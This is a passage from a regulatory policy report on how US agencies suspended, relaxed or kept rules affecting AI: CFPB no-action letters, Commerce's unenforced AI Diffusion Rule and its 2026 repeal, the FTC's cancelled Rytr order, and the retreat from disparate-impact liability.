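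In its January 2025 *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters*, the CFPB argued that the letters had distorted competition. Other companies had similar models, but Upstart became a market leader after it received the first letter, which outsiders apparently took as an endorsement. Upstart's shares began trading on 16 December 2020, 16 days after the bureau renewed the company's no-action letter. The platform had handled about 80,000 loans in total by 2017. In 2021 alone, its partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion.

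The timing is suggestive, but companies prepare a stock listing for months, and the bureau did not show how much of the growth came from the letter. Rivals could have applied for their own letters, but they could not rely on Upstart's, the way companies can sometimes rely on SEC letters issued to others. They also could not copy the testing that had satisfied the bureau, because the compliance plan was secret.

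Upstart took on obligations that its rivals did not have, reporting to the bureau every quarter and later giving an outside monitor access to its model and data. According to American Banker, Matthew Bruckner, a law professor at Howard University, credited the company for accepting this scrutiny and thought many other companies probably had similar disparities. But he also saw a possible weakness in no-action letters, since the disparities had arisen while one was in force. The public learned much more from the monitor's reports, produced under a private agreement, than from the data the bureau obtained for its letters.

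In December 2020 the bureau also granted a broader form of protection to Payactiv, which lets workers collect earned wages before payday. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) explains that the bureau declared that Payactiv's product was not "credit" and gave the company a safe harbour from liability under the Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to disclose what their loans cost. No other company in the business received such an approval. In June 2022 the bureau told Payactiv that it was considering ending the approval because the company appeared to be advertising it as an endorsement. Payactiv asked the bureau to end it, and the bureau agreed.

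The bureau let its whole policy on no-action letters expire that September, saying the policy had failed to promote innovation that helped consumers. ICBA, the trade group for community banks, defended the letters as fostering innovation (*CFPB ending no-action letter, sandbox policies*, 2022).

### A stricter policy that lasted four months

The January 2025 policy brought the letters back with conditions designed to prevent a repeat of the Upstart and Payactiv cases:

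- An applicant had to show that its product met a need that existing products did not. Wider access to the product was not enough.
- The bureau would invite the applicant's competitors to apply, and would not approve a letter on any topic for a single firm.
- It would publish applications and take comments for 60 days.
- It would generally refuse applications from former bureau lawyers acting as outside counsel.
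- Companies could not apply if they were under investigation, or had faced an enforcement action under federal consumer finance law in the previous five years.
- Recipients could not advertise their letters.
- Letters expired after two years, and ended automatically if the company materially changed the product without an approved modification.

Recipients would get firmer protection than Upstart had in 2017. They could reasonably rely on the bureau's commitments, and if the bureau ended a letter, it would not usually penalise them for what they had done under it. States and private plaintiffs could still sue.

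These conditions would have made favouritism harder, but they also gave companies less reason to apply. Bureau officials had already told Nielson that firms might not want to pay to go first. Under the conditions, the first applicant would reveal its plans, wait at least two months, and then share the benefit with competitors. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *The CFPB Issues Revised Sandbox and No-Action Letter Policies* (2025) criticised the restrictions on former bureau lawyers and on companies with past enforcement actions, calling them significant.

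The policy would have been hard for an AI lender to use because any material change to its product would have automatically ended the letter. The bureau expected to decide on modifications within 30 days, but the 30 days would start only once it had declared the application complete. It justified automatic termination by accusing past recipients of "bait-and-switch" tactics, agreeing terms and then changing their products. The only changed product it described was Upstart's, and Upstart had given the notice its letter required.

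The bureau introduced the policy without public comment, days before President Trump returned to office, as the law firm Husch Blackwell noted in *CFPB Reboots Policy Statements for No-Action Letters and Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025). The bureau's new leadership withdrew it on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* describes the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", but the bureau does not appear to have adopted a new policy on no-action letters since.

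Companies now have less need of a no-action letter. *From heavy hand to light touch*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counts one enforcement action by the bureau in 2025, down from 27 in 2024. The bureau has also committed to avoiding "novel legal theories", according to Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test*, and federal agencies have retreated from disparate-impact liability altogether. An AI lender therefore has little to fear from the bureau at present, even without a letter. It benefits from this retreat without having to give the bureau anything in return, whereas Upstart had to supply test results and submit changes to its model in exchange for its protection.

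## The AI Diffusion Rule: chip export controls that were never enforced

In May 2025 the Department of Commerce announced in a press release that it had told its officers not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of export controls that companies would have had to follow starting two days later. Unlike Upstart's no-action letters, which protected one company, the announcement protected every exporter of advanced AI chips, and Commerce asked for nothing in return. The rule stayed in the federal regulations for another 18 months. For much of that time exporters were unsure exactly which duties Commerce had suspended, including a duty that applied to sales to Chinese companies.

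### What the rule required

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of American technology that has military uses. It had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The AI Diffusion Rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, extended licensing to the whole world and then made exceptions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the treatment of a sale depended mainly on where the chips were going:

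- Exporters could send chips to a set of allies and partners without a licence.
- For most other countries, BIS would normally approve licences until the country had received its allocation of chips, and after that would refuse them.
- For countries under an American arms embargo, including China, it would normally refuse from the start.
- Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards a country's allocation, but this exception did not cover embargoed countries.

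Large cloud companies could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres around the world. A company that held one had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States. A company with 100,000 chips could place up to 25,000 outside the allied group, but no more than 7,000 in any one country, so placing all 25,000 would have required at least four countries.

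The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run a copy of it. Companies would have needed permission to export the weights of closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more computational operations. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public and any closed model less powerful than the best public one, so the controls would have covered fewer models as public ones improved.

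The rule itself gave companies a grace period to comply, until 15 May 2025 for most provisions and until January 2026 for a few. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the rule, explains that Congress had called for export rules that were "transparent, predictable, and timely", and that the delay would give companies time to study the rule and comment on it.

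### The arguments over the rule

Biden's officials argued that more capable models would help untrained people develop chemical or biological weapons, and would support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. They wanted the largest clusters of chips, which companies need to train such models, to stay in the United States and closely allied countries. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, also said the rule would counter "serious circumvention" of the existing controls. Buyers can evade a licence requirement that covers only some countries by ordering through others, and worldwide licensing would have let BIS see those orders.

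Chip companies and allied governments protested the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an account of the controls by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a public comment arguing that American companies need users all over the world because they learn from how people use their models. The comment cited the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a sign that the American lead was not assured. The Trump administration objected that the rule would stifle innovation, burden companies with new requirements and offend dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

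Supporters and opponents of the rule both wanted American technology to dominate and wanted to keep it from China. They disagreed about what a country would do once it reached its chip allocation. The rule would have given the United States some control over foreign data centres if the country accepted the limit or met American security conditions to get more chips, but it would have helped China if the country bought Chinese chips instead. Because the rule never operated, there is no evidence of which would have happened.

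### Suspension by press release

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, which he called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The bureau said it planned to publish a regulation formalising the rescission and would issue a replacement later. The website version said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, but a PDF dated the day before said it had "initiated" one, which was more accurate because an agency can repeal a regulation only by issuing another.

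Commerce's promise not to enforce the rule changed exporters' incentives more than the federal promises to cannabis companies and Upstart had changed theirs, because only Commerce enforces the export regulations and neither states nor private plaintiffs could bring the cases it gave up. In the deterrence model, the probability of a penalty fell almost to zero for as long as the administration kept the promise, and only a later administration could raise it for shipments already made.

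Replacing the rule took much longer than suspending it. BIS sent the White House a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" on 26 February 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026), and Commerce withdrew it in March. By August the administration was working on a narrower rule about Chinese companies' use of AI servers in other countries, according to *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (Tom's Hardware).

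The suspension caused a problem for companies that had wanted to use parts of the rule. Besides new restrictions, the rule contained new permissions, including one that let manufacturers move chips between countries for development, production and storage. An agency's promise not to punish people who ignore a restriction leaves open whether they may still use a permission in the same document. Morrison Foerster says it remained unclear which parts of the rule were still valid.

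### Why Congress's auditor called the press release a rule

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement fell under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires an agency to send every new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to disapprove the rule through a special procedure. Commerce had not submitted the announcement to Congress or GAO. GAO answered Warren in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) on 12 May 2026, a day short of a year after the press release.

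GAO first separated the planned repeal from the instruction not to enforce. It agreed with Commerce that the repeal was not yet a final decision, because the department had taken none of the required steps. The AI Diffusion Rule was therefore still legally in force, and GAO had to decide only whether the instruction to officers was itself a rule.

Commerce argued that the instruction was not final either. It relied on the federal courts' test, under which an agency's action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. In Commerce's view, the press release merely told the public how the department intended to use its enforcement discretion.

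GAO replied that the courts' test determines when a private party may sue, not when Congress may review an agency's action. It then compared the instruction with draft guidance on which another part of Commerce had requested public comments. In 2024, GAO had found that the draft was not a rule because the agency planned to revise it. Commerce had neither invited comments on the instruction to its export officers nor planned to reconsider it, so GAO treated it as a final decision about enforcement.

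The legal definition of a rule covers agency statements that apply in the future and carry out law or policy. The press release easily met this definition because Commerce issued it, it covered everyone subject to the AI Diffusion Rule, and it adopted a new policy for the future.

That left three exceptions in the Act. The first covers rules about a particular party, so it could not apply to an announcement that covered a whole industry. The second covers internal management and personnel, and GAO rejected it because the press release was mainly about relief for companies. The third gave Commerce its best argument because it covers rules of agency procedure that do not "substantially affect the rights or obligations" of outsiders, and an instruction to enforcement staff looks like procedure.

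GAO accepted that the instruction concerned procedure but found that it substantially affected outsiders. Commerce was "operating as though the rule has been rescinded", so companies no longer had to obtain the licences or file the reports that the rule required. GAO had reached a similar conclusion in January 2026, when the credit union regulator announced that some credit unions could stop reporting overdraft fee income. Commerce had also weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

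### The border memo and the student loans

Commerce cited earlier decisions in which GAO had found that agencies did not have to submit changes in enforcement to Congress. One concerned the "zero-tolerance" memo of 2018, in which the Justice Department told prosecutors to charge people who had entered the country illegally. Earlier administrations had often not prosecuted them. GAO reasoned that illegal entry was a crime both before and after the memo, so the department had only moved its prosecutors to different cases. GAO reached a similar decision in 2023 about the end of a programme that made some migrants wait in Mexico for their immigration hearings, because the law on who could stay did not change.

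GAO also discussed a closer comparison, the 12-month "on-ramp" that the Department of Education gave student loan borrowers when payments resumed after the pandemic. During that year, the department would not treat borrowers who missed payments as in default, report them to credit bureaus or send their debts to collectors. But payments were still due, interest still accrued, and the usual penalties would apply once the year was over. GAO found that the on-ramp changed only when the department would check compliance, not the borrowers' obligations.

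The border memo is a weaker contrast than GAO's reasoning suggests. The AI Diffusion Rule had not been repealed either, and exporters who ignored it were still violating it, just as people who crossed the border illegally before 2018 were breaking the law. The memo also made enforcement stricter, so GAO's decision about it does not show how the office would treat a memo that relaxed enforcement. The chip rule differed in practice because Commerce had stopped applying any part of it to anyone, gave no end date, and planned to repeal it.

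The student loan decision gives agencies clearer guidance. The on-ramp was a grace period with an end date, and borrowers' duty to pay kept costing them money during it. Commerce's instruction was not to enforce the rule at all. Under GAO's approach, an agency that wants to relax a rule without going to Congress has a better chance if it sets an end date, keeps the duty in force, or only ranks violations by priority. The court that blocked DAPA had made a similar distinction, under a different statute, between using discretion and adopting a binding policy.

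### What the decision could not compel

GAO found that the Congressional Review Act required Commerce to submit its policy of not enforcing the rule to Congress before the policy could take effect. It did not find that Commerce lacked the power to suspend the rule, and it did not tell the department to start enforcing it. GAO cannot penalize Commerce for failing to submit the policy. The Act also bars judicial review of decisions made under it, and most courts have read this as preventing lawsuits over rules that agencies never submitted.

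Congress could have used the decision to vote on a resolution disapproving the policy. But the resolution would have needed President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and he was unlikely to sign one against his own administration. Even a successful resolution would have cancelled only the general policy. Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, Commerce could probably still have declined, case by case, to act against exporters.

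The law firm Pillsbury concluded that companies would have to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. The rule was legally in force despite a promise not to enforce it, and GAO had found that the promise should have gone to Congress first. A company that relied on the promise faced little risk from the current administration but somewhat more from the next one, which could cite GAO's decision to argue that the non-enforcement policy had never validly taken effect.

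### An older requirement in the same paragraph

The suspension also cast doubt on a restriction that predated the AI Diffusion Rule. Since November 2023, BIS had required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, in another country under an American arms embargo, or in Macau. The requirement applied wherever the buyer itself was located, so a Chinese company could not avoid the controls by ordering through a subsidiary in Malaysia.

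The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, to a different section of the export regulations, as part of a new paragraph that required a licence for every destination in the world. When Commerce told its officers not to enforce the rule, exporters could read the instruction as suspending either the whole paragraph or only what the rule had added. The press release did not mention the older requirement. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* traces the uncertainty to this sequence of changes. When GAO described the licences that companies no longer had to obtain, it cited the same paragraph without separating out the older requirement.

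On Friday 29 May 2026, an anonymous paper claiming that "the floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded that Sunday with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Exporters had asked whether BIS was still enforcing the 2023 requirement, and it wrote, "The answer is yes." BIS kept its promise not to enforce the licence requirement for other destinations, but that promise did not cover chips for companies with headquarters or parents in China. The guidance came 19 days after GAO's decision, which evidently had not led Commerce to drop the non-enforcement policy.

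BIS states in its guidance that it introduced the requirement on 17 November 2023 and that the AI Diffusion Rule only transferred it. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington, instead treats the requirement as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. If that were right, the 2025 press release would have suspended it. BIS's account is more reliable on this point because BIS wrote both rules.

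The guidance is less reliable on what exporters should have understood in 2025. It describes the earlier announcement as covering only the AI Diffusion Rule's "new compliance requirements". The press release had criticised those requirements, but its instruction not to enforce the rule wasn't limited to them. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* acknowledges that companies may have broken the law inadvertently because the whole industry was confused about how to apply the policy. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) likewise describes an ambiguity created by the rollback. Beijing criticised the guidance, though lawyers told the South China Morning Post that it was more a clarification than a new restriction (Liu, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*,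 2026).

BIS was lenient towards data centres that already had the chips. Genuine operators who otherwise followed the export regulations could go on using, storing and servicing the chips "until further notice". BIS made no such promise to the exporters who had sold them, and referred those exporters to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations. Greenberg Traurig thought this might signal closer attention from enforcement staff. The government usually has five years to bring a case, so it could pursue an unlicensed sale made in June 2025 until June 2030, during the next presidential term.

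### Whether there was a gap, and how large

Nobody has published a count of the chips that Chinese companies bought through foreign subsidiaries during that year. One person in the chip industry with detailed knowledge of supply chains put the number in the hundreds of thousands, according to Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* repeats the estimate and suggests that such purchases could explain a 366% rise in shipments of AI chips to Malaysia. The rise is weak evidence for the estimate, because companies from many countries were building data centres in Southeast Asia at the time, and smuggling could account for some of the increase.

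Commerce denied that there had been a gap. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance clarified requirements "that have been in place since 2023". Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed, saying that it already treated licences as necessary for sales to companies headquartered in China and that the guidance confirmed its customer vetting was correct, according to Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms*.

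Officials privately spent the week arguing over what their own policy had been for the past year, Hawkins reported in the Bloomberg article *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*. Some feared they had narrowed the restrictions on China much further than they intended. When asked whether BIS had issued any other written communication confirming the loophole, an official said the agency was reviewing its records.

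The denial is legally convincing. Commerce had repealed neither the 2023 requirement nor the paragraph that now contained it, so the duty to get a licence never lapsed. But that duty does little to deter exporters who believe the regulator has suspended it. Nvidia's statement suggests that it, the largest seller, did not rely on the looser reading, though chips also reach buyers through server makers and distributors, whose practices are harder to know. FDD infers from the leniency towards data centres that some of them must have held chips sold without the required licences. That is plausible, but BIS may have been lenient only to keep cautious operators from shutting down.

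Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the State Department under Biden, pointed out that the guidance did not settle whether BIS was enforcing separate checks on orders placed with chip factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is supposed to examine such orders closely. Without enforcement, a Chinese company might have its own chip designs made at TSMC instead of buying finished chips.

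### The formal repeal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, 22 months after issuing it. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the old rule "has never been enforced". The new rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, and BIS will consider comments submitted by 19 January 2027. The AI Diffusion Rule was also an interim final rule. Commerce could therefore have used the same quick procedure to repeal it in 2025, without waiting to settle on a replacement.

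The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement and the controls on model weights. BIS kept the permission that lets manufacturers move chips between countries during production, which ended the doubt about whether they could use it. It also restored the earlier licence requirements for particular groups of countries. Repealing a regulation does not ordinarily erase violations committed while it was in force, so a later administration could in principle still bring cases over shipments made while Commerce was promising not to enforce the rule.

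The main new control restricts remote access to chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent time on them in someone else's data centre, and neither the 2023 requirement nor the May guidance prevented that. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre supplying significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips would reach it, based on Nvidia's published specifications. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users of online shops and social media.

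Data centres that already supplied this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster warns that BIS also makes contestable claims in the rule about the legal status of data centres that previously gave Chinese companies remote access. Those operators had relied on existing rules that did not clearly forbid this, so they may have to defend their past conduct as well as change their current practices.

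BIS also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if exporters report the shipments. For the chip factories, BIS narrowed the ways designers in some countries can show that their chips do not need a licence. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as a way to close loopholes that China had used "for years".

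*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Washington Post reported that the scandal led to Huang's removal, but Trump helped reinstate him later in November, according to Raw Story's *Cracks emerge in Trump's Cabinet as Nvidia CEO's return blindsides China hawks* (2026). The scandal was probably not the only cause of the rule, since the administration had been preparing controls on remote access since at least August. Five days before BIS filed the rule, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump had approved action three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held it up.

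How strictly Commerce will enforce the new rule is uncertain. On the day BIS filed it, Trump told reporters that he understood "both sides" of the debate, that acting could cause "a blow-up with China", and that he would make a decision (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly criticised Commerce as too soft on chip exports to China. Commerce will now decide which data centres get licences and which exporters to pursue.

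## AI cases that US consumer and civil-rights agencies dropped or kept

Commerce had a published rule to suspend. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles competition and consumer protection, instead regulates AI mostly by bringing cases under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Its AI policy therefore depends heavily on which readings of that ban it is willing to argue. In December 2025 it gave up one reading and cancelled a year-old order against a small software company. In the same period, federal civil-rights and lending regulators retreated from disparate impact, a much broader legal theory that matters a great deal for AI models.

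### Rytr's review generator

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant with 43 settings for different kinds of text, such as emails, blog posts and song lyrics. Starting in April 2021, one setting drafted product reviews. A customer entered a few keywords or a product title, chose a tone, and could request up to three versions. Customers who paid $29 a month could generate unlimited text.

In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of violating Section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC alleged that the tool added specific details the customer had never supplied, so a review would almost certainly be false if someone posted it. It counted 24 subscribers who had each generated more than 10,000 drafts. Its main charge was that Rytr had given customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive others. It also called the service unfair. Under the Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes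 or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

Rytr agreed to a settlement that barred it for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose (*Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment*, Federal Register, 2024). It had already withdrawn its review-writing feature. The Commission made the order final on 16 December 2024, with its two Republican members dissenting.

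In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) argued that the main charge stretched an old doctrine. Courts had used it against suppliers whose products had no honest use, such as punch boards made for illegal lotteries, and against companies that gave others false marketing claims to repeat. The doctrine could also cover a product with both honest and dishonest uses, but only if the seller knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would deceive people. Without that condition, he wrote, the theory would cover the makers of pencils and word processors. He also thought it was too early to regulate AI aggressively, and that restricting a writing tool threatened free speech.

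Melissa Holyoak, the other dissenter, wrote that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted any of the tool's drafts. She also thought the agency had ignored the tool's benefits. Someone reviewing a dog shampoo, for example, might read in a draft that it reduced shedding, remember that their own dog had shed more, and write a more useful review. More broadly, she worried that companies study settlements and change their practices to fit legal theories that no judge has tested.

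### The set-aside and its two grounds

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to make sure investigations begun under the previous administration did not rely on theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the agency to review its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek to change or set aside any that imposed such a burden. Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025) put their number at more than a dozen.

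On 22 December the Commission's only two members, Chairman Ferguson and a fellow Republican, voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, called this the first FTC action to carry out the plan. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, the agency had reopened orders on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, nearly always to modify them rather than cancel them.

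The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives two grounds. The first is that the complaint never described a violation of Section 5, because it did not allege that Rytr knew of any deception or that customers had published false reviews. McDowell and Gorecki, lawyers who analysed the complaint, found the main charge unusual because the FTC normally pairs it with an allegation that somebody deceived consumers.

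The gap may have been fixable, though. A subscriber who generated 10,000 drafts between April 2021 and September 2024 averaged at least eight a day. Even if every request produced three drafts, that is more than two requests a day for over three years. Few honest customers have that much to review, and Rytr had the records. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts seemed likely to be fake if anyone used them. The commissioners also moved too quickly from saying that the complaint failed to show a violation to saying that Rytr had not committed one, since Rytr may have known more than the complaint alleged.

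No judge has ruled on either position, because Rytr settled in 2024 and consented to the cancellation in 2025. Holyoak's objection to untested settlements also applies to the cancellation. The Commission had invited public comments on the settlement, but it needed to notify only Rytr to reopen the case, and Rytr waived its right to notice.

The second ground, that the order unduly burdened innovation, depends on the first. The commissioners reasoned that the order was a burden because it corrected no violation and so benefited nobody. They gave no example of a product it had held back. The direct burden on Rytr was probably small, since the order covered one abandoned feature out of 43. An indirect burden on other developers is more plausible, because they might have limited useful tools for fear of being blamed for their customers' fraud, but the commissioners did not try to estimate it.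 They also did not have to decide whether slowing innovation would be enough reason to cancel an order that corrected a real violation.

A business that posts fake reviews still breaks the law after the Rytr decision, and the FTC sent warning letters about reviews to ten companies the same day. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025) therefore goes too far in calling the decision "a green light for scammers". But stopping one supplier is easier than stopping thousands of customers who post under false names, and the FTC has made cases against suppliers harder to bring.

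### What happened to the other AI orders

The order against Rytr is the only cancelled one in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), a survey of the agency's AI work published in August, and no other cancellation appears to have followed by early December. After the Rytr decision, Advertising Law Updates, a law firm's blog, expected a sustained effort to undo the previous administration's AI cases. One reason no such effort is visible so far may be that many of those cases concerned false claims about AI, which the new leadership also wants to punish. In the Rytr decision, the commissioners cited with approval a January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had exaggerated what its AI legal service could do.

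Outsiders cannot easily tell what happened to the investigations that the FTC had to review under the plan. The agency usually keeps investigations confidential, so it can drop one without leaving a public record. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq found no new cases over what AI products can do, as opposed to what their sellers say about them. New rules are also unlikely. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among the rules it was preparing (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

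### The retreat from disparate impact

The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact liability, which does not require intent to discriminate, in employment law in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which told agencies to "deprioritize" enforcement of every law to the extent that it includes such liability. Agencies also had to review pending cases and existing court settlements that relied on it. Three months later, the AI Action Plan required a similar review of the FTC's AI orders.

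The order's main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will choose people by race or sex to even out the results, which is itself discrimination. Justice Scalia raised a similar concern in 2009. Defenders of disparate impact answer that unequal results alone do not break the law, since an employer can defend a test that the job requires.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, cannot repeal the 1991 statute, but it can stop working on disparate-impact cases. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the agency had told staff in an internal memo to close all charges based solely on disparate impact by the end of the month. Workers need a notice from the agency before they can sue, and they generally have 90 days after receiving it to file. A later EEOC can take up disparate-impact charges again,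 but workers who missed that deadline will usually have lost their claims.

This matters especially for AI because the harm from a hiring or credit model usually shows up only in statistics. Suppose a model screens 200 men and 200 women for a job and passes 60 men and 40 women. Women pass at two-thirds of the men's rate, below the four-fifths that federal guidelines have long treated as a warning sign. The model may have had no information about anyone's sex. It may have marked down applicants with gaps in their employment, who are more often women. This can happen without anyone at the company intending or noticing it.

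A rejected woman sees only her own result. To suspect the model, she would need to know how it treated the other 399 applicants, and the employer holds those records. The EEOC can demand them during an investigation, but a private plaintiff usually has to file a lawsuit and survive a motion to dismiss first. Some plaintiffs manage this. Derek Mobley, who said more than 100 employers had rejected him through screening software made by Workday, persuaded a federal judge in May 2025 to let other older applicants join his age discrimination claim. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting him a year earlier.

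The change in lending is harder to reverse. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact, so regulators had relied partly on Regulation B, the rule that implements the Act. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to amend Regulation B to say that the Act does not cover disparate impact. The final rule is dated May 2026 and took effect on 21 July, according to *CFPB Rule Summaries*, a list kept by NASCUS, the association of state credit union supervisors.

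A later CFPB would need another rulemaking to restore the old position. The Act also protects lenders that follow one of the bureau's rules in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. That could give every lender firmer protection than Upstart got from its first no-action letter, without requiring the testing Upstart agreed to. Courts can still interpret the Act for themselves, since a 2024 Supreme Court decision ended their practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, so a lender that deliberately uses a stand-in for race in its model still risks liability.

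### False claims, children and the October subpoenas

Companies that lie to their customers about AI have gained little from these changes, because the FTC still sues them. The SEC likewise pursues companies that lie to investors about AI. The cases below come from DiResta's survey and a speech by Mufarrige (2026), *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*.

| Company | What it told customers | What the FTC alleged | Terms |
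|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Its software detected AI-written text with 98.3% accuracy | Its own tests found 53.2% on non-academic text | No more false or unsupported claims |
| Air AI | Its "conversational AI" could replace customer service staff, and buyers would earn substantial income | Buyers did not earn the promised profits | $18 million judgment and a ban on selling business opportunities |
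| FBA Machine | Online shops run with AI software would bring guaranteed income | It defrauded customers of more than $15 million | $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended, and a similar ban |
| MindSift, 1010 Digital Works and a media conglomerate | "Active Listening" aimed advertisements using conversations near smart devices | It used no voice data and resold email lists | $930,000 in total |

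In each case the seller itself made the false statement, so the FTC did not have to prove what the seller knew about its customers' plans. Unusually, the companies in the last case exaggerated how much they invaded people's privacy.

Protecting children online is another stated priority. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they monitor the harm their chatbots may do to children and teenagers. The orders were for a study, and the FTC did not charge the companies. The agency has also sued over children's data, including a suit against the maker of a robot toy that shared data with a company in China.

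The FTC has also promised not to enforce a privacy rule where it thinks the rule discourages companies from protecting children. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule requires many websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13. But a site may have to collect data to find out whether a user is a child, which Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2026) describes as a chicken-and-egg problem. In February 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 not to bring cases under the rule against general or mixed-audience sites that collect data without consent solely to check ages. The policy does not cover sites aimed mainly at children.

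The policy statement, the FTC's *COPPA*, sets six conditions:

- The site uses the data only to check ages.
- It deletes the data promptly afterwards.
- It shares the data only with outside firms that it has checked and that promise in writing to protect and delete it.
- It tells parents and children what it collects.
- It keeps the data reasonably secure.
- It takes reasonable steps to choose a method that is likely to be accurate.

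The site must also follow the rest of the rule on children's data, so it can lose the protection over an unrelated violation. The FTC announced this safe harbour without changing the law. It kept the right to sue in individual cases, and the promise lasts until the agency amends the rule or withdraws the statement. The promise does not bind state attorneys general, who can also enforce the children's privacy statute. Mufarrige rejected "ill-informed" suggestions that the FTC was reducing enforcement, and promised aggressive action against companies that claim the protection without meeting the conditions. The statement is more demanding than Commerce's suspension of the chip rule, because companies must protect the data to qualify.

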